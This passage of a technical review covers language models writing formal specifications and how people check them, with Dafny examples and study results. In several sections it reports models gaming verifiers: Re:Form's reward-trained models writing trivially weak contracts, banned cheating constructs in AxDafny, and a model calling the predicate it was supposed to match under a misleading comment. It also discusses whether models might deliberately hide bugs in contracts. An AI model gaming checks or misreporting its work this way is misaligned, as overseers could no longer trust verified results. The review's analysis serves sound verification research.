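The overall success rate was 31.4%, far below the result for Dafny. But the models were older (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o) and had only one attempt. Separation logic also needs many more hints. The models changed what the code did in 9% of the outputs, so a reviewer would have to compare the code with the original as well as read the contract.

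To see what went wrong, the researchers repaired 354 failed outputs by hand, mostly for functions with low success rates. They found 1,652 errors:

- **Compile errors (23%)** stopped VeriFast from reading the specification, for example because the contract was in the wrong place.
- **Practical errors (71%)** left out help that VeriFast needed, such as an instruction to replace the name of a condition with its definition.
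- **Theoretical errors (6%)** were mistakes in the logic. One loop invariant recorded that an array had ten elements, but not that they were all zero.

English contracts led to nearly half of the theoretical errors. Of the 116 contracts that the models weakened, 114 had started in English.

At least two of the researchers judged whether each output contract meant the same as the original, and they disagreed more than 275 times on the 909 outputs based on English. They attribute the disagreements to ambiguity in the English descriptions, which they had prepared themselves. A better model would make fewer mistakes in notation, but it couldn't determine the intended meaning from an ambiguous description.

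### What a reviewer gains

Because postconditions are formal, a tool can compare several that a model wrote for one docstring, search for an input on which they allow different outputs, and show it to a reviewer. She can then decide whether [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] should become [1, 3, 4] or [1, 2, 3, 4] without reading any logic. For `find`, she could decide whether a search for 5 in [5, 5] may return 1. The answer depends on what callers need, which neither the model nor the verifier can determine from the docstring.

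This works only if the candidates differ. When GPT-4 wrote a single specification for removing duplicates in Dafny, it used the wrong reading, and the proof did not show that there was another. Asking for several versions helps, but they may all use the same reading.

In these studies, people had usually settled the question in advance by writing tests with expected answers. A team translating its own docstrings may have no such tests, or may have taken the expected answers from the existing code, which is dangerous if the code is faulty. Just three examples per problem improved Expecto's results considerably, so a few well-chosen cases, including one that the contract should reject, are probably worth a reviewer's time.

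Once she has chosen a reading, she should correct the docstring too. If the contract allows any position where `key` occurs, "the position of key" should become "a position of key". Otherwise the docstring will still be ambiguous to the next person or model that reads it.

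## Specifications that language models write for faulty code

A team that asks a model to turn a docstring into a contract often doesn't know whether the code is correct. If the code is faulty, a contract that captures the requirement should fail to verify, so a contract that verifies is faulty too.

### Three bad contracts for `find`

Suppose a model leaves out the clause about absent keys in the Dafny contract for `Find` and writes only these postconditions:

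```
ensures -1 <= r < a.Length
ensures r >= 0 ==> a[r] == key
```

The correct binary search satisfies both lines, but so does a body containing only `return -1`. The specification is weak, meaning that a wrong program can also satisfy it.

Now suppose the code has a bug. It starts with `hi := a.Length - 1` instead of `hi := a.Length`, so it never looks at the last element, and a search for 5 in [3, 5] returns −1. A model that works out what `find` does by reading this code might add the following clause, where `<==>` means "if and only if":

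```
ensures r < 0 <==> forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length - 1 ==> a[i] != key
```

Dafny verifies the faulty code once the loop invariants are adjusted to match. This is a misled specification, because it describes the behaviour of the faulty code instead of the requirement. If a programmer later corrects the search, Dafny will reject the correct version.

A vacuous specification has a precondition that no input satisfies, so every program meets it. For example:

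```
requires a.Length > 0
requires forall i, j :: 0 <= i < a.Length && 0 <= j < a.Length
                        ==> a[i] < a[j]
```

The author wanted each element to be smaller than the ones after it, but forgot to require i < j. When i and j are both 0, the condition becomes a[0] < a[0], which is false. A body that returns 17 therefore meets any postcondition. (Dafny may need a line that reads `a[0]` before Z3 tries the positions that expose the contradiction.) Calling this method from verified code soon exposes the mistake, because no caller can prove that its array meets the condition. The proof doesn't reveal the mistake if only unverified code calls the method.

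### What happened on 903 wrong programs

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured how often models make such mistakes. They took 500 programming-contest problems, each with an English description, tests and human-written solutions. For each problem they chose one correct solution and up to two that gave wrong answers, for a total of 1,403 C programs, 903 of them wrong.

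Three models were given the description and the code, without being told whether the code was right, and were asked for a specification in ACSL, a contract language for C. The verifier Frama-C then tried to prove that the code met the specification.

A failed proof doesn't show that a specification is faithful, since the specification may be wrong in some other way or too hard to prove. The researchers therefore converted each specification into runtime checks and ran the wrong program on up to 40 tests, giving priority to tests it was known to fail. When the proof had failed, they counted the specification as faithful if the checks rejected more than 40% of the runs with wrong answers, and as wrong otherwise. When the proof had succeeded, they labelled the specification weak or misled.

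| Result on the 903 wrong programs | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formed specifications | 727 | 490 | 513 |
| Faithful | 235 | 222 | 219 |
| Wrong, and the proof failed | 156 | 103 | 109 |
| Misled, and the proof passed | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| Weak, and the proof passed | 6 | 35 | 33 |
| Unclassified | 303 | 82 | 116 |

Each model produced a faithful specification for about a quarter of the wrong programs. GPT-5.5 wrote many more well-formed specifications than the other two, but hardly any more faithful ones. The researchers note that it tends to write complex specifications with extra definitions, which their checks often couldn't handle, so some of its 303 unclassified specifications may be faithful.

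Frama-C accepted 33 of GPT-5.5's specifications for wrong code, or 4.5% of the well-formed ones. It also accepted few of the model's specifications for correct code (126 on 500 programs), so about one in five of the programs that passed across the whole benchmark were wrong. For GPT-5.4-mini, more wrong programs passed than correct ones (83 against 73).

These proportions depend on the mix of programs, and this benchmark has nearly twice as many wrong programs as correct ones. If only one program in ten were wrong, then at the same rates about 2% of the programs that passed with GPT-5.5's specifications would be wrong, and 7% with GPT-5.4-mini's.

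False passes were most common on the simplest code. Frama-C accepted 29 of GPT-5.4-mini's 67 well-formed specifications for wrong programs with no branches or loops. It accepted none of GPT-5.5's 207 for wrong programs with nested loops. But it also accepted only 5 specifications for the 172 correct programs with nested loops, so a failed proof on complicated code is very weak evidence of a bug.

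### How far to trust the labels

The researchers also labelled 150 of the specifications by hand, and their labels agreed moderately with the automatic ones (Cohen's kappa between 0.51 and 0.57 for the three models). The rule for "faithful" looks too lenient, because it sets no limit on how many right answers the checks may reject. Even a postcondition of `false`, which rejects every answer, would qualify. In the sample, however, the researchers labelled 41 specifications faithful and the rule labelled only 29, so the estimate of a quarter may be too low.

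The rule for telling misled specifications from weak ones is harder to interpret. It counts a specification as misled if the runtime checks reject more than a certain share of the program's runs. But Frama-C has already proved that the program meets the specification on every input the precondition allows, so under the rule as Wang and colleagues describe it, the checks should reject a run only if the input breaks the precondition. The clause that copied the bug in `find` would accept every run of the faulty code, so the rule would count it as weak rather than misled. People and the rule did find the same number of misled specifications in GPT-5.5's sample (19), which is some reassurance, but the total of 33 false passes is more reliable than the split between 27 and 6.

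The researchers turned off the models' thinking mode, which lets them reason at length before answering, and the models might do better with it on. On the other hand, contest problems are short and unusually precise, while most docstrings leave much more room for a model to fill a gap by looking at the code.

### Why a repair loop can make things worse

Specifications that copy the code are easier to prove. In one contest problem, a shape starts as a single cell and gains all the cells next to it at each step. The correct program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it copied this formula into the postcondition, and Frama-C proved it at once. When it was also given the description, it defined the number of cells step by step, as the description did. This definition is closer to the requirement, but proving that it equals the formula takes induction, and Frama-C failed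 to prove it.

The formula happened to be right. If it had been wrong, the same shortcut would have produced a misled specification, and a tool that revises a specification until the proof passes would push the model towards that specification. Faria and colleagues had great success using verifier errors to guide revisions, but their programs were correct.

Wang and colleagues designed a loop, RULER, to avoid the problem. The model first works out the preconditions and postconditions from the description alone. It receives the code only after this step, then writes the full specification and gets Frama-C's response. A language model acting as judge decides whether to continue, and it may end the loop after a failed proof if it considers the specification faithful.

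| Faithful specifications for the 903 wrong programs | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 235 | 222 | 219 |
| Description first, then code | 256 | 220 | 204 |
| The same, with up to three repairs | 251 | 291 | 257 |

Repair helped the two models that had written fewer well-formed specifications. GPT-5.5's results peaked after one round of repair and then fell, ending slightly below its score without repair. On correct code, the same repair loop raised GPT-5.5's successes from 126 to 166. An error message about correct code means that the specification or its proof hints need work, but with faulty code the error may be the right result, and the models couldn't reliably tell when it should be left in place.

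The study also tested HoarePrompt, in which a model describes the program's state in English at each step and then judges whether the program is correct. On a subset of 557 programs, GPT-5.5 with this method accepted 87.5% of the correct programs and 6.4% of the wrong ones. With formal specifications and a single prompt, the figures for the whole benchmark were 25.2% and 3.7%. Asking the model in English was much more useful for finding bugs in programs like these, but it gives only the model's opinion, with no proof that anyone else can check.

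### Rewarding a model for passing

Training can make weak specifications more common. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train small models to write Dafny specifications for existing code. At first they rewarded a model for correct syntax and for passing the verifier. Its pass rate rose, but its specifications got steadily weaker compared with reference specifications. It had learned to leave out clauses that were hard to prove and to write trivial ones.

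Their remedy was an extra reward for matching or exceeding the reference. Let P and Q be the reference precondition and postcondition, and P′ and Q′ the model's. The model earns the reward if Dafny can prove both of these:

- P ⇒ P′
- P ⇒ (Q′ ⇒ Q)

The model's contract must accept every input the reference accepts and guarantee at least as much about the result. The weak contract for `find` fails the `Q′ ⇒ Q` test because, for the array [5] and the key 5, a result of −1 satisfies the weak contract but not the full one. With this reward, the pass rate dropped slightly and the specifications stopped getting weaker.

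This remedy depends on the reference being right. In Re:Form, another language model had written the references by annotating the code, and the task was to describe what the code does. If the code is faulty, the strongest contract it satisfies describes the fault exactly. The main version of the training also kept the reward for passing the verifier, which a contract that states the intended behavior can't earn when the code is faulty. The extra reward therefore discourages weak specifications but may encourage ones that present faults as intended behavior.

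### Banned constructs and trivial programs

A model can also cheat when someone else has written the specification. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes Dafny code and proofs for a given contract. The system rejects any file that contains `assume`, `{:axiom}`, `{:verify false}` or `{:extern}`. It also checks that every original `requires` and `ensures` clause remains, and uses a language model to check for subtler tricks, such as redefining a condition so that it is always true.

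A file that adds `requires false` passes the check on clauses because it still contains all the original ones, but its contract is now vacuous. The benchmark's rules therefore forbid any change to the specification that comes with the problem.

None of this helps if that specification is bad. Breen and colleagues had drafted their specifications for 250 contest problems with a model's help. A language model compared each draft with the original problem and flagged 14 (5.6%) as needing correction. One represented a set of chosen objects as a list but didn't forbid duplicates, so a program could have chosen the same object twice. The researchers corrected all 14, but this check doesn't measure how many mistakes the model missed.

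They also tested the specifications with trivial programs. No placeholder body verified against any specification. In the 234 cases where they could try a body that returned a constant or an empty result, that body didn't verify either. This test would catch the weak contract for `find`, because `return -1` verifies against it, but not the misled contract, which `return -1` breaks whenever the key is near the start of the array.

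Finally, they ran the agent's verified solutions to easy and medium problems on the contests' own tests. Of 127 solutions, 38 passed, 83 ran out of time and 6 ran out of memory. None failed because of a wrong answer. The 38 passes are good evidence that the specifications for those problems are correct, but a program that runs out of time may never reach the test that would have exposed a mistake. The timeouts also show that the specifications set no limit on running time.

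### Mutation and tests

Mutation testing extends the idea of trivial programs. A tool makes many small changes to the code, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, and runs the verifier on each altered program, or mutant. If a mutant still verifies, the contract may be too weak to rule out the change. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier tool, IronSpec, which uses mutation among other checks, found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems.

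A surviving mutant may also be harmless, because some changes don't affect what a program does. In Silva and colleagues' study, mutation scores were the only automatic evidence for 324 methods. Of the 72 methods with strong specifications, 61 had surviving mutants, while 21 methods with weak specifications had none.

Mutation does not help detect misled specifications. For example, if a tool changes `hi := a.Length - 1` to `hi := a.Length` in the faulty `find`, it repairs the bug. The misled contract then rejects the repaired program, and the tool counts that rejection as a success for the contract.

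A test can expose the mistake if its expected answer comes from the requirement. Searching [3, 5] for 5 should return 1, which the incorrect contract doesn't allow. The difficulty is choosing the right test, since searching the same array for 3 wouldn't expose the mistake.

### Certificates of strength and weakness

DafnyCert replaces such hints with evidence that Dafny can check. It calls a specification strong if, for every input the precondition allows, exactly one output satisfies the postcondition. To show this, it calls the method twice on the same input and asks Dafny to prove that the results are equal. For `Find`, the central part would be:

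```
var r := Find(a, key);
var s := Find(a, key);
assert r == s;
```

Dafny checks the assertion here using the contract of `Find`, not its body, so it can prove the assertion only if the contract allows just one result.

The tool shows that a specification is weak by finding another body that meets the same contract and an input on which the two bodies give different results. One method in the study calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too big. The benchmark had labelled its specification strong, but the postcondition requires only `result >= 0`, so a body that always returns 0 also verifies. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original body returns 462.

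Silva and colleagues obtained certificates for 3,910 verified methods from two benchmarks, and 85% of the specifications were weak. In one benchmark, the labels came from a language model's output, and 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong in single-method files were weak. In the other, people had assigned the labels, and 19 of the 185 specifications labelled strong were weak.

The tool produced 91% of the certificates automatically. The researchers wrote four by hand and gave the other 336 methods to an AI agent, for about $90. Nobody has to trust the agent, because a separate program rebuilds the fixed parts of each certificate, rejects unproved assumptions and runs Dafny again. It also tests for vacuous specifications by having Dafny try to prove `false`. A successful proof means the precondition is contradictory, but a failed one doesn't rule that out, because the solver may have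 missed the contradiction, as it might with the vacuous contract for `find`.

A specification can be weak in this sense and still be right. For example, the contract for `Find` is right if its callers will accept any position where `key` occurs.

A strong specification can also be wrong. If the precondition of `Find` required strictly increasing elements, no value could occur twice, and the misled contract would allow exactly one result for every input. It would therefore qualify as strong, but its result for the last element would be −1. The researchers found a real case in the human-labelled benchmark, where a specification determined a single output that differed from the one in the task description. A certificate of strength shows that a contract allows only one result, but someone still has to compare that result with the requirement.

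### Two readings of the same text

Another defence is to formalize the requirement twice, independently, and compare the results. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) tried this on 96 descriptions of who may take part in a clinical trial. One model extracted the numerical conditions, such as limits on age or weight, and these became a Dafny predicate called `MatchSpec`. A second model extracted its own conditions from the same text and wrote a method to decide whether a patient was eligible. It had access to the names and types of the variables in `MatchSpec`, but not the limits. Dafny then tried to prove that the method always gave the same answer as the predicate.

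In an earlier version, both models received the same list of facts, already extracted from the text. Dafny verified 50 of 52 methods at the first attempt, but this meant little because the shared list left no room for the models to interpret the text differently.

When GPT-4.1-mini filled both roles and read each description separately for each role, the two readings agreed on 54 of the 91 comparable descriptions (59.3%). They contradicted each other on 26.4%, and on the rest one reading had conditions that the other lacked. The readings agreed on 33 of the 42 descriptions with up to three conditions, but on only 2 of the 13 with eight or more. Some disagreements were small but important for a patient. In one trial, one reading required an age over 18 and the other required at least 18.

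Maji told one model to read the text literally and the other to work out the clinical intent, inferring limits where necessary. Some of the disagreement therefore came from the instructions, so the 59.3% figure is not a clean measure of how often two careful readings differ. The models were also fairly old, although a newer pair agreed even less often, on 34.4% of the descriptions.

In a different pairing, with the weaker GPT-4.1-nano writing the method, one apparent agreement was false. The key line was:

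```
eligible := MatchSpec(age, bmi);
```

The method calls the predicate it was supposed to match, so the proof succeeds whatever the predicate requires. Maji caught this by searching the code for the predicate's name. That search would have missed a less direct shortcut.

When two readings conflict, a reviewer knows which sentence to check but not which reading is right. Readings that agree may still contain the same mistake.

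*AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026) tests English specifications in a related way. A model writes a specification from a programmer's conversation with an AI assistant and the resulting code. A second agent, which has seen neither, rebuilds the program from the specification. Across 72 real projects, the rebuilt programs scored an average of 5.06 out of 6. But the graders check the new program partly against the original, so a specification that accurately records a bug can still score well. The method is good at revealing omissions but much worse at revealing misunderstandings in the original code.

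### Mistakes, rewarded shortcuts and deception

A specification that copies a fault from the code looks the same whether the model made a mistake or meant to hide the fault. These studies contain plenty of evidence of mistakes. Wang and colleagues asked models to write specifications for checking code against its requirement, and the models copied faults into some of the specifications even though nothing in the task rewarded them for hiding a fault.

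Re:Form shows that rewards can systematically produce bad specifications. Training made trivial specifications more common because they earned the reward, and this could happen without any intent to mislead readers. Wen and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a model against a few simple tests.

A model would be deliberately deceptive if it recognized the real requirement and then wrote a different one so that a verifier or reviewer would accept the code. None of these studies shows this or was designed to test for it. The closest example is the method that called `MatchSpec`. A comment in it said that the text gave no numerical limits, so the method would impose none, but the next line imposed whatever limits `MatchSpec` contained. The comment was misleading, but anyone who read the code could see the call.

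With HoarePrompt, GPT-5.5 could identify most of the wrong programs when asked in English, but it wrote faithful specifications for only about a quarter of them. The model may not have been hiding bugs it knew about, since writing a specification that Frama-C can process is a harder task and HoarePrompt used more than four times as much text per program. A better test would ask a model for its opinion of the code and a contract in the same session, then look for cases where it identified the bug but wrote a contract that hid it.

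The right defences depend on whether the model is making honest mistakes or trying to pass the checks. Honest mistakes aren't tailored to any particular check, so even a simple search for banned constructs catches some of them. A model that was trying to pass could write a contract like the misled one for `find`, which survives mutation and can even earn a certificate of strength. Tests are harder to get round if their answers come from the requirement and the model never sees them.

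## People checking formal specifications

DafnyCert can prove that a contract allows only one result, but a person still has to decide whether that result is correct. Several experiments have tested how well people make such decisions. The clearest finding is that people tend to approve a specification whether or not it is correct.

### Capture the flag

Signal temporal logic (STL) describes how values may change over time. For example, G[0,10](x < 5) means that x stays below 5 from time 0 to time 10. Roboticists use such formulas to limit where a robot may go, and often claim that people can easily interpret them. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers that made this claim, none of which had tested it on anyone but their own authors.

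In one experiment, 62 people from the general public and from formal methods research groups each judged 30 specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. To win, the blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red agents. A specification was valid if every plan that satisfied it won the game. Participants could answer that a specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed a losing plan. They had practised with feedback beforehand and earned more money for correct answers.

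On average they were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33%, and answering "valid" every time would give about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid.

Participants were right more often than wrong when a specification was valid, but the reverse was true when it allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

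Participants who were more familiar with formal methods scored slightly higher (a rank correlation of 0.28). The 13 people who were familiar with them were highly confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong. Participants saw specifications as raw formulas, decision trees, and indented text with the symbols translated into English. They preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their scores.

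### How this compares with reading a Dafny contract

Someone reviewing a Dafny contract must similarly check whether every result the contract allows is acceptable. For example, the weak contract for `find` lacks the clause about absent keys. A reviewer who thinks of a search for 5 in [3, 5] will see that the contract allows the right answer, 1. She may stop there, making the same mistake as someone who stops at the first winning plan, and not notice that the contract also allows −1.

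However, the tasks and the people doing them differ enough that the 45% figure is a poor guide to how often programmers would misjudge a contract. A contract for `find` relates the input of one call to its result, while the game required people to imagine paths through a grid over time. Most participants had no background in formal methods, and all were new to the task. A Dafny reviewer is usually a programmer who knows the system and can run the verifier.

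The bias towards approval seems more likely to carry over, because it also appears among trained people. Siu and colleagues report that earlier studies found it in computer scientists reading Z, another specification language. They also found signs of it when they reanalysed data from a study of linear temporal logic (LTL).

### Familiar words with unfamiliar meanings

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) reports that study, which began after a speaker at a research colloquium explained LTL incorrectly and the audience didn't notice. LTL has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The researchers first collected common mistakes from 90 students, then tested three more groups on translation in both directions. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

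| Group | LTL to English | English to LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

Many reading errors involved "until". In LTL, "red until green" means the green light eventually comes on and the red light stays on up to that moment. Half of the larger group of students, and 9 of the 11 who thought aloud, showed signs of believing that green might never come on. Others thought red had to go off when green came on. In writing, the most common mistake was leaving out "always", so that a rule meant for every moment applied only to the first.

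*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, also found mistakes among experts. Reading formulas was easier than writing them, which is mildly encouraging for a team that has people review specifications written by a model. But these participants only had to explain what a formula meant, and a reviewer also has to decide whether that is what the program should do.

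### Programmers judging postconditions

The closest experiment to contract review is by Kaufman and Murali, who asked programmers to judge whether postconditions written by a language model were correct. The programmers could also see each function's code and docstring. They recognized 74% of the correct postconditions as correct, but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. They were about equally confident in both cases.

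The gap in accuracy between correct and incorrect postconditions was widest for a function that returns the values two lists share, sorted and without repeats. With shorter variable names, the incorrect postcondition was:

```
assert ret == sorted([v for v in l1
                      if v in l2 and ret.count(v) == 1])
```

If l1 is [1, 1, 2] and l2 is [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1]. The right side of the assertion keeps both copies of 1 from l1 and gives [1, 1], so the assertion fails even though the answer is correct. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this postcondition noticed that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version approved it.

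Programmers who caught an incorrect postcondition took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 for those who accepted one. Experience with Python or with writing assertions didn't predict who would do well. In a second study, ten developers explained their reasoning aloud. When they judged a postcondition wrong, they usually worked through a counterexample, mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had.

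*SpecSyn* (2026) asked 17 graduate students trained in the contract language ACSL to rate specifications for C functions. The students rated the SpecSyn tool's specifications about as highly as the reference ones, both for helping them understand the program and for capturing its intended behavior. These ratings are weak evidence of quality, because programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study confidently approved incorrect postconditions.

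Other recent studies look at people writing specifications with AI help. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, by Faria and colleagues, reports that seven master's students succeeded on 85.7% of the Dafny tasks they did with the tool it describes. *Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?* (2025) found no improvement when students used ChatGPT to write specifications in another language, B. The Dafny students had a verifier and tests to help them find their mistakes.

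None of these experiments compares people reviewing a docstring with people reviewing a contract for the same function. Whether programmers catch more mistakes in contracts than in prose is therefore unknown. Kaufman and Murali do cite a study by Wu and colleagues in which formally verified assertions helped people understand programs.

### The prose inside a contract

A contract also contains natural language, in the names of its predicates and variables and in its comments. *When Names Disappear* (2025) describes code as having two channels of meaning, one in its structure and the other in its names and docstrings. A verifier uses only the structure. If a programmer renames a predicate everywhere, Dafny still has to prove the same claim.

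Here is a specification for sorting a sequence, Dafny's type for a list whose contents can't change. The length of s is written |s|.

```
predicate Sorted(s: seq<int>)
{
  forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |s| ==> s[i] <= s[j]
}

// s and t contain the same values
predicate SameElements(s: seq<int>, t: seq<int>)
{
  |s| == |t|
}

method Sort(s: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures Sorted(r)
  ensures SameElements(s, r)
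{
  r := seq(|s|, _ => 0);
}
```

Dafny verifies `Sort` even though its body returns a sequence of zeros, because `SameElements` compares only the lengths. Given [3, 5, 3], the method returns [0, 0, 0], which is in order and has three elements. The two `ensures` lines look like a complete description of sorting, but the name and the comment are both false, and Dafny doesn't check either of them.

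This weak specification is harder to spot than the weak contract for `find`, which was missing a clause, because this one has a clause whose name matches exactly what a reviewer is looking for.

### How much misleading names matter

Good names generally help programmers. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (2022) describes an experiment in which professional C# developers found faults faster when variable names were whole words than when they were abbreviations or single letters. Bad names can cancel this advantage. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) reports a study by Avidan and Feitelson in which some of the original developers' names misled readers so badly that consecutive letters of the alphabet would have been better.

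Language models have the same weakness. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) gave models a piece of code and two descriptions, and asked which description fitted. The code had its original names, neutral ones such as `func0` and `var1`, or names from an unrelated program. In the last case, the wrong description described that unrelated program. The table shows how often each model chose correctly.

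| Model | Original names | Neutral names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

For three of the four models, neutral names made almost no difference, so the models could work out what the code did from its structure. Misleading names still led them to the wrong answer. However, a misleading variable name had little effect on questions about that variable's type when the nearby code settled the answer.

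These models are old, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. The experiments also used ordinary code. Contracts may mislead more easily, because a reader often sees `SameElements(s, r)` without its definition, which may be in another file.

### Looking behind the names

The simplest remedy is to replace each predicate with its definition, which a tool can do automatically. The second postcondition of `Sort` then becomes `|s| == |r|`, which few programmers would mistake for a claim about the elements.

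A subtler mistake could survive. Suppose the definition were:

```
|s| == |t| && forall x :: x in s <==> x in t
```

A definition that requires only equal lengths and the same set of values allows a sort that turns [3, 3, 5] into [3, 5, 5]. The correct definition is `multiset(s) == multiset(t)`, which also compares how many times each value occurs. Most of Kaufman and Murali's programmers missed the error even though they had the full text of the postcondition about shared values. Expanding predicates into their definitions can also make a contract very long when predicates depend on other predicates.

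A second option is to keep the definitions separate but give the predicates neutral names and remove the comments. The contract then guarantees `P1(r)` and `P2(s, r)`, and reviewers have to look up `P2` before they can approve it. Such a contract is slower to read. Neutral names also made models worse at a different task, judging whether a single description fitted the code. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 88% to 80% because it rejected more correct descriptions. It therefore seems best to use neutral names for a separate audit and keep the real names for everyday work, though no one seems to have tested this on people reviewing contracts.

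### Showing examples

Siu and colleagues proposed asking people to choose between several specifications and showing them examples of what each allows. Prasad, Austen and colleagues built a tool called PICK that does both, described in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*. PICK collects several candidate specifications, finds cases on which they disagree, and asks the user whether to accept each case. It drops a candidate after two answers that contradict it.

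PICK was tested on regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings. In one problem, the pattern had to match words made of a and b, at least two letters long, with a b in every even position. The pattern `((a|b)b)+` looks right but matches only words of even length. Of the 50 people who only read the four candidates, 19 chose it. PICK can expose the error by prompting the user about a word such as "aba", which fits the description but not the pattern.

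| Problem | Reading the candidates | PICK, candidates shown | PICK, candidates hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words of a and b | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Calendar dates | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| 24-hour times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |

Each figure is the share of 50 people who got the right result. The gains on the first two problems are large. None of the 13 people in the reading group who regularly used regular expressions solved both. The gain on times was significant only when the candidates were hidden, and there was no significant gain on variable names.

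The result for dates needs some caution because none of the candidates was correct. The right outcome was to eliminate them all, which a user can also do by making a few careless mistakes. But the other problems did have a correct candidate, and Prasad and colleagues also found that PICK improved accuracy on access-control policies, which are much longer.

PICK works only for languages in which a program can always decide whether two specifications are equivalent. Dafny's contracts are too expressive for that, but a tool could still search small inputs for outputs that a contract allows. For `Sort`, it could show a reviewer the input [3, 3, 5] with the outputs [3, 3, 5], [3, 5, 5] and [0, 0, 0]. The contract allows all three, but she would accept only the first. She wouldn't have to suspect `SameElements` beforehand, which matters because the developers who thought aloud seldom looked for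 a counterexample until they had doubts.

Examples, like any set of tests, can miss a mistake, including one in the precondition. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) describes test contracts, written for the study, that earned perfect scores on their postconditions although their preconditions excluded every input the program had to handle. A reviewer of `Sort` should therefore also see some inputs and confirm that the contract accepts them.

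### A library of reviewed predicates

Many contracts need the same few conditions, such as that a list is sorted or that two lists have the same elements. A team could define these conditions once in a shared library, review them carefully, and require every contract to use them. A reviewer who sees `SameElements` in a contract would then only have to check that it is the library's version, which a tool can confirm.

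This would have caught the false definition in the example. It also concentrates risk, because one bad definition would weaken every contract that used it. And a reader can still misunderstand a correct definition. LTL's operators are in effect a small library that experts reviewed long ago, yet people keep misreading "until". Names need review too. In the LTL tool that Greenman and colleagues used, the operator for "in the next state" was originally called `after`, which in English could mean any later time. They renamed it `next_state`, and their data suggest that this helped. `SameElements` doesn't make clear whether repeats count, so `IsRearrangementOf` would be a better name.

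### Translating the contract back into prose

A reviewer who finds logic hard to read may ask a language model what the contract means. For `Sort`, the model might answer that the method returns the same elements in ascending order. If it relied on the name `SameElements`, it has repeated the false claim in more convincing words. Shen and colleagues found this tendency when models summarized code with misleading names taken from an unrelated program. The summaries shifted towards that program's meaning but remained closer to the correct summary.

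Even an accurate translation of a contract has the same problem as a docstring, because nothing fails if the text is false or goes out of date. A reviewer who approves the translation instead of the contract is therefore trusting unchecked text. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, programmers with no comment were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for those whose comment omitted part of the postcondition. That difference may be due to chance, but the incomplete comments made people more confident.

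Translating specifications into English with fixed rules, as in the capture-the-flag experiment, would avoid invented claims, but the English text in that experiment didn't help people judge the specifications any better. A model's translation is more useful for finding disagreements between a contract and its docstring. A tool can replace the names in the contract with neutral ones before the model translates it, and the reviewer can then compare the translation with the original docstring. If the translation mentions only equal lengths but the docstring says the elements must be the same, the reviewer knows which definition to read.

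### The case for contracts all the same

Programmers who miss half of the incorrect postconditions are a weak safeguard. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that formal specifications are nevertheless becoming the only scalable way to check AI-written code, because developers increasingly accept such code with little or no review. This approach depends on someone reviewing the specifications properly, but contracts have some advantages that make them easier to review.

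Formal specifications are usually shorter than the code they describe. The contract for `Sort` would be the same two lines whether the code used a simple sorting method or a version of TimSort. Some specifications, such as the one for TimSort's `mergeCollapse`, aren't shorter, but a caller doesn't need to read those.

Every word in a contract also has a fixed meaning. The name `SameElements` is misleading, but two reviewers who disagree about what it means can settle it by looking up the definition. If they disagree about whether "the position of key" in a docstring means the first position or any position, they have no such definition to consult.

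A single example can refute a false contract. The input [3, 5, 3] with the output [0, 0, 0] shows that the contract for `Sort` is too weak. The lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] refute the postcondition that 90% of programmers failed to reject, and a computer running a few random tests would probably have found a similar pair in less than a second. The programmers had no such help, so a fairer experiment would let reviewers run the contracts and would give a second group only the docstring.
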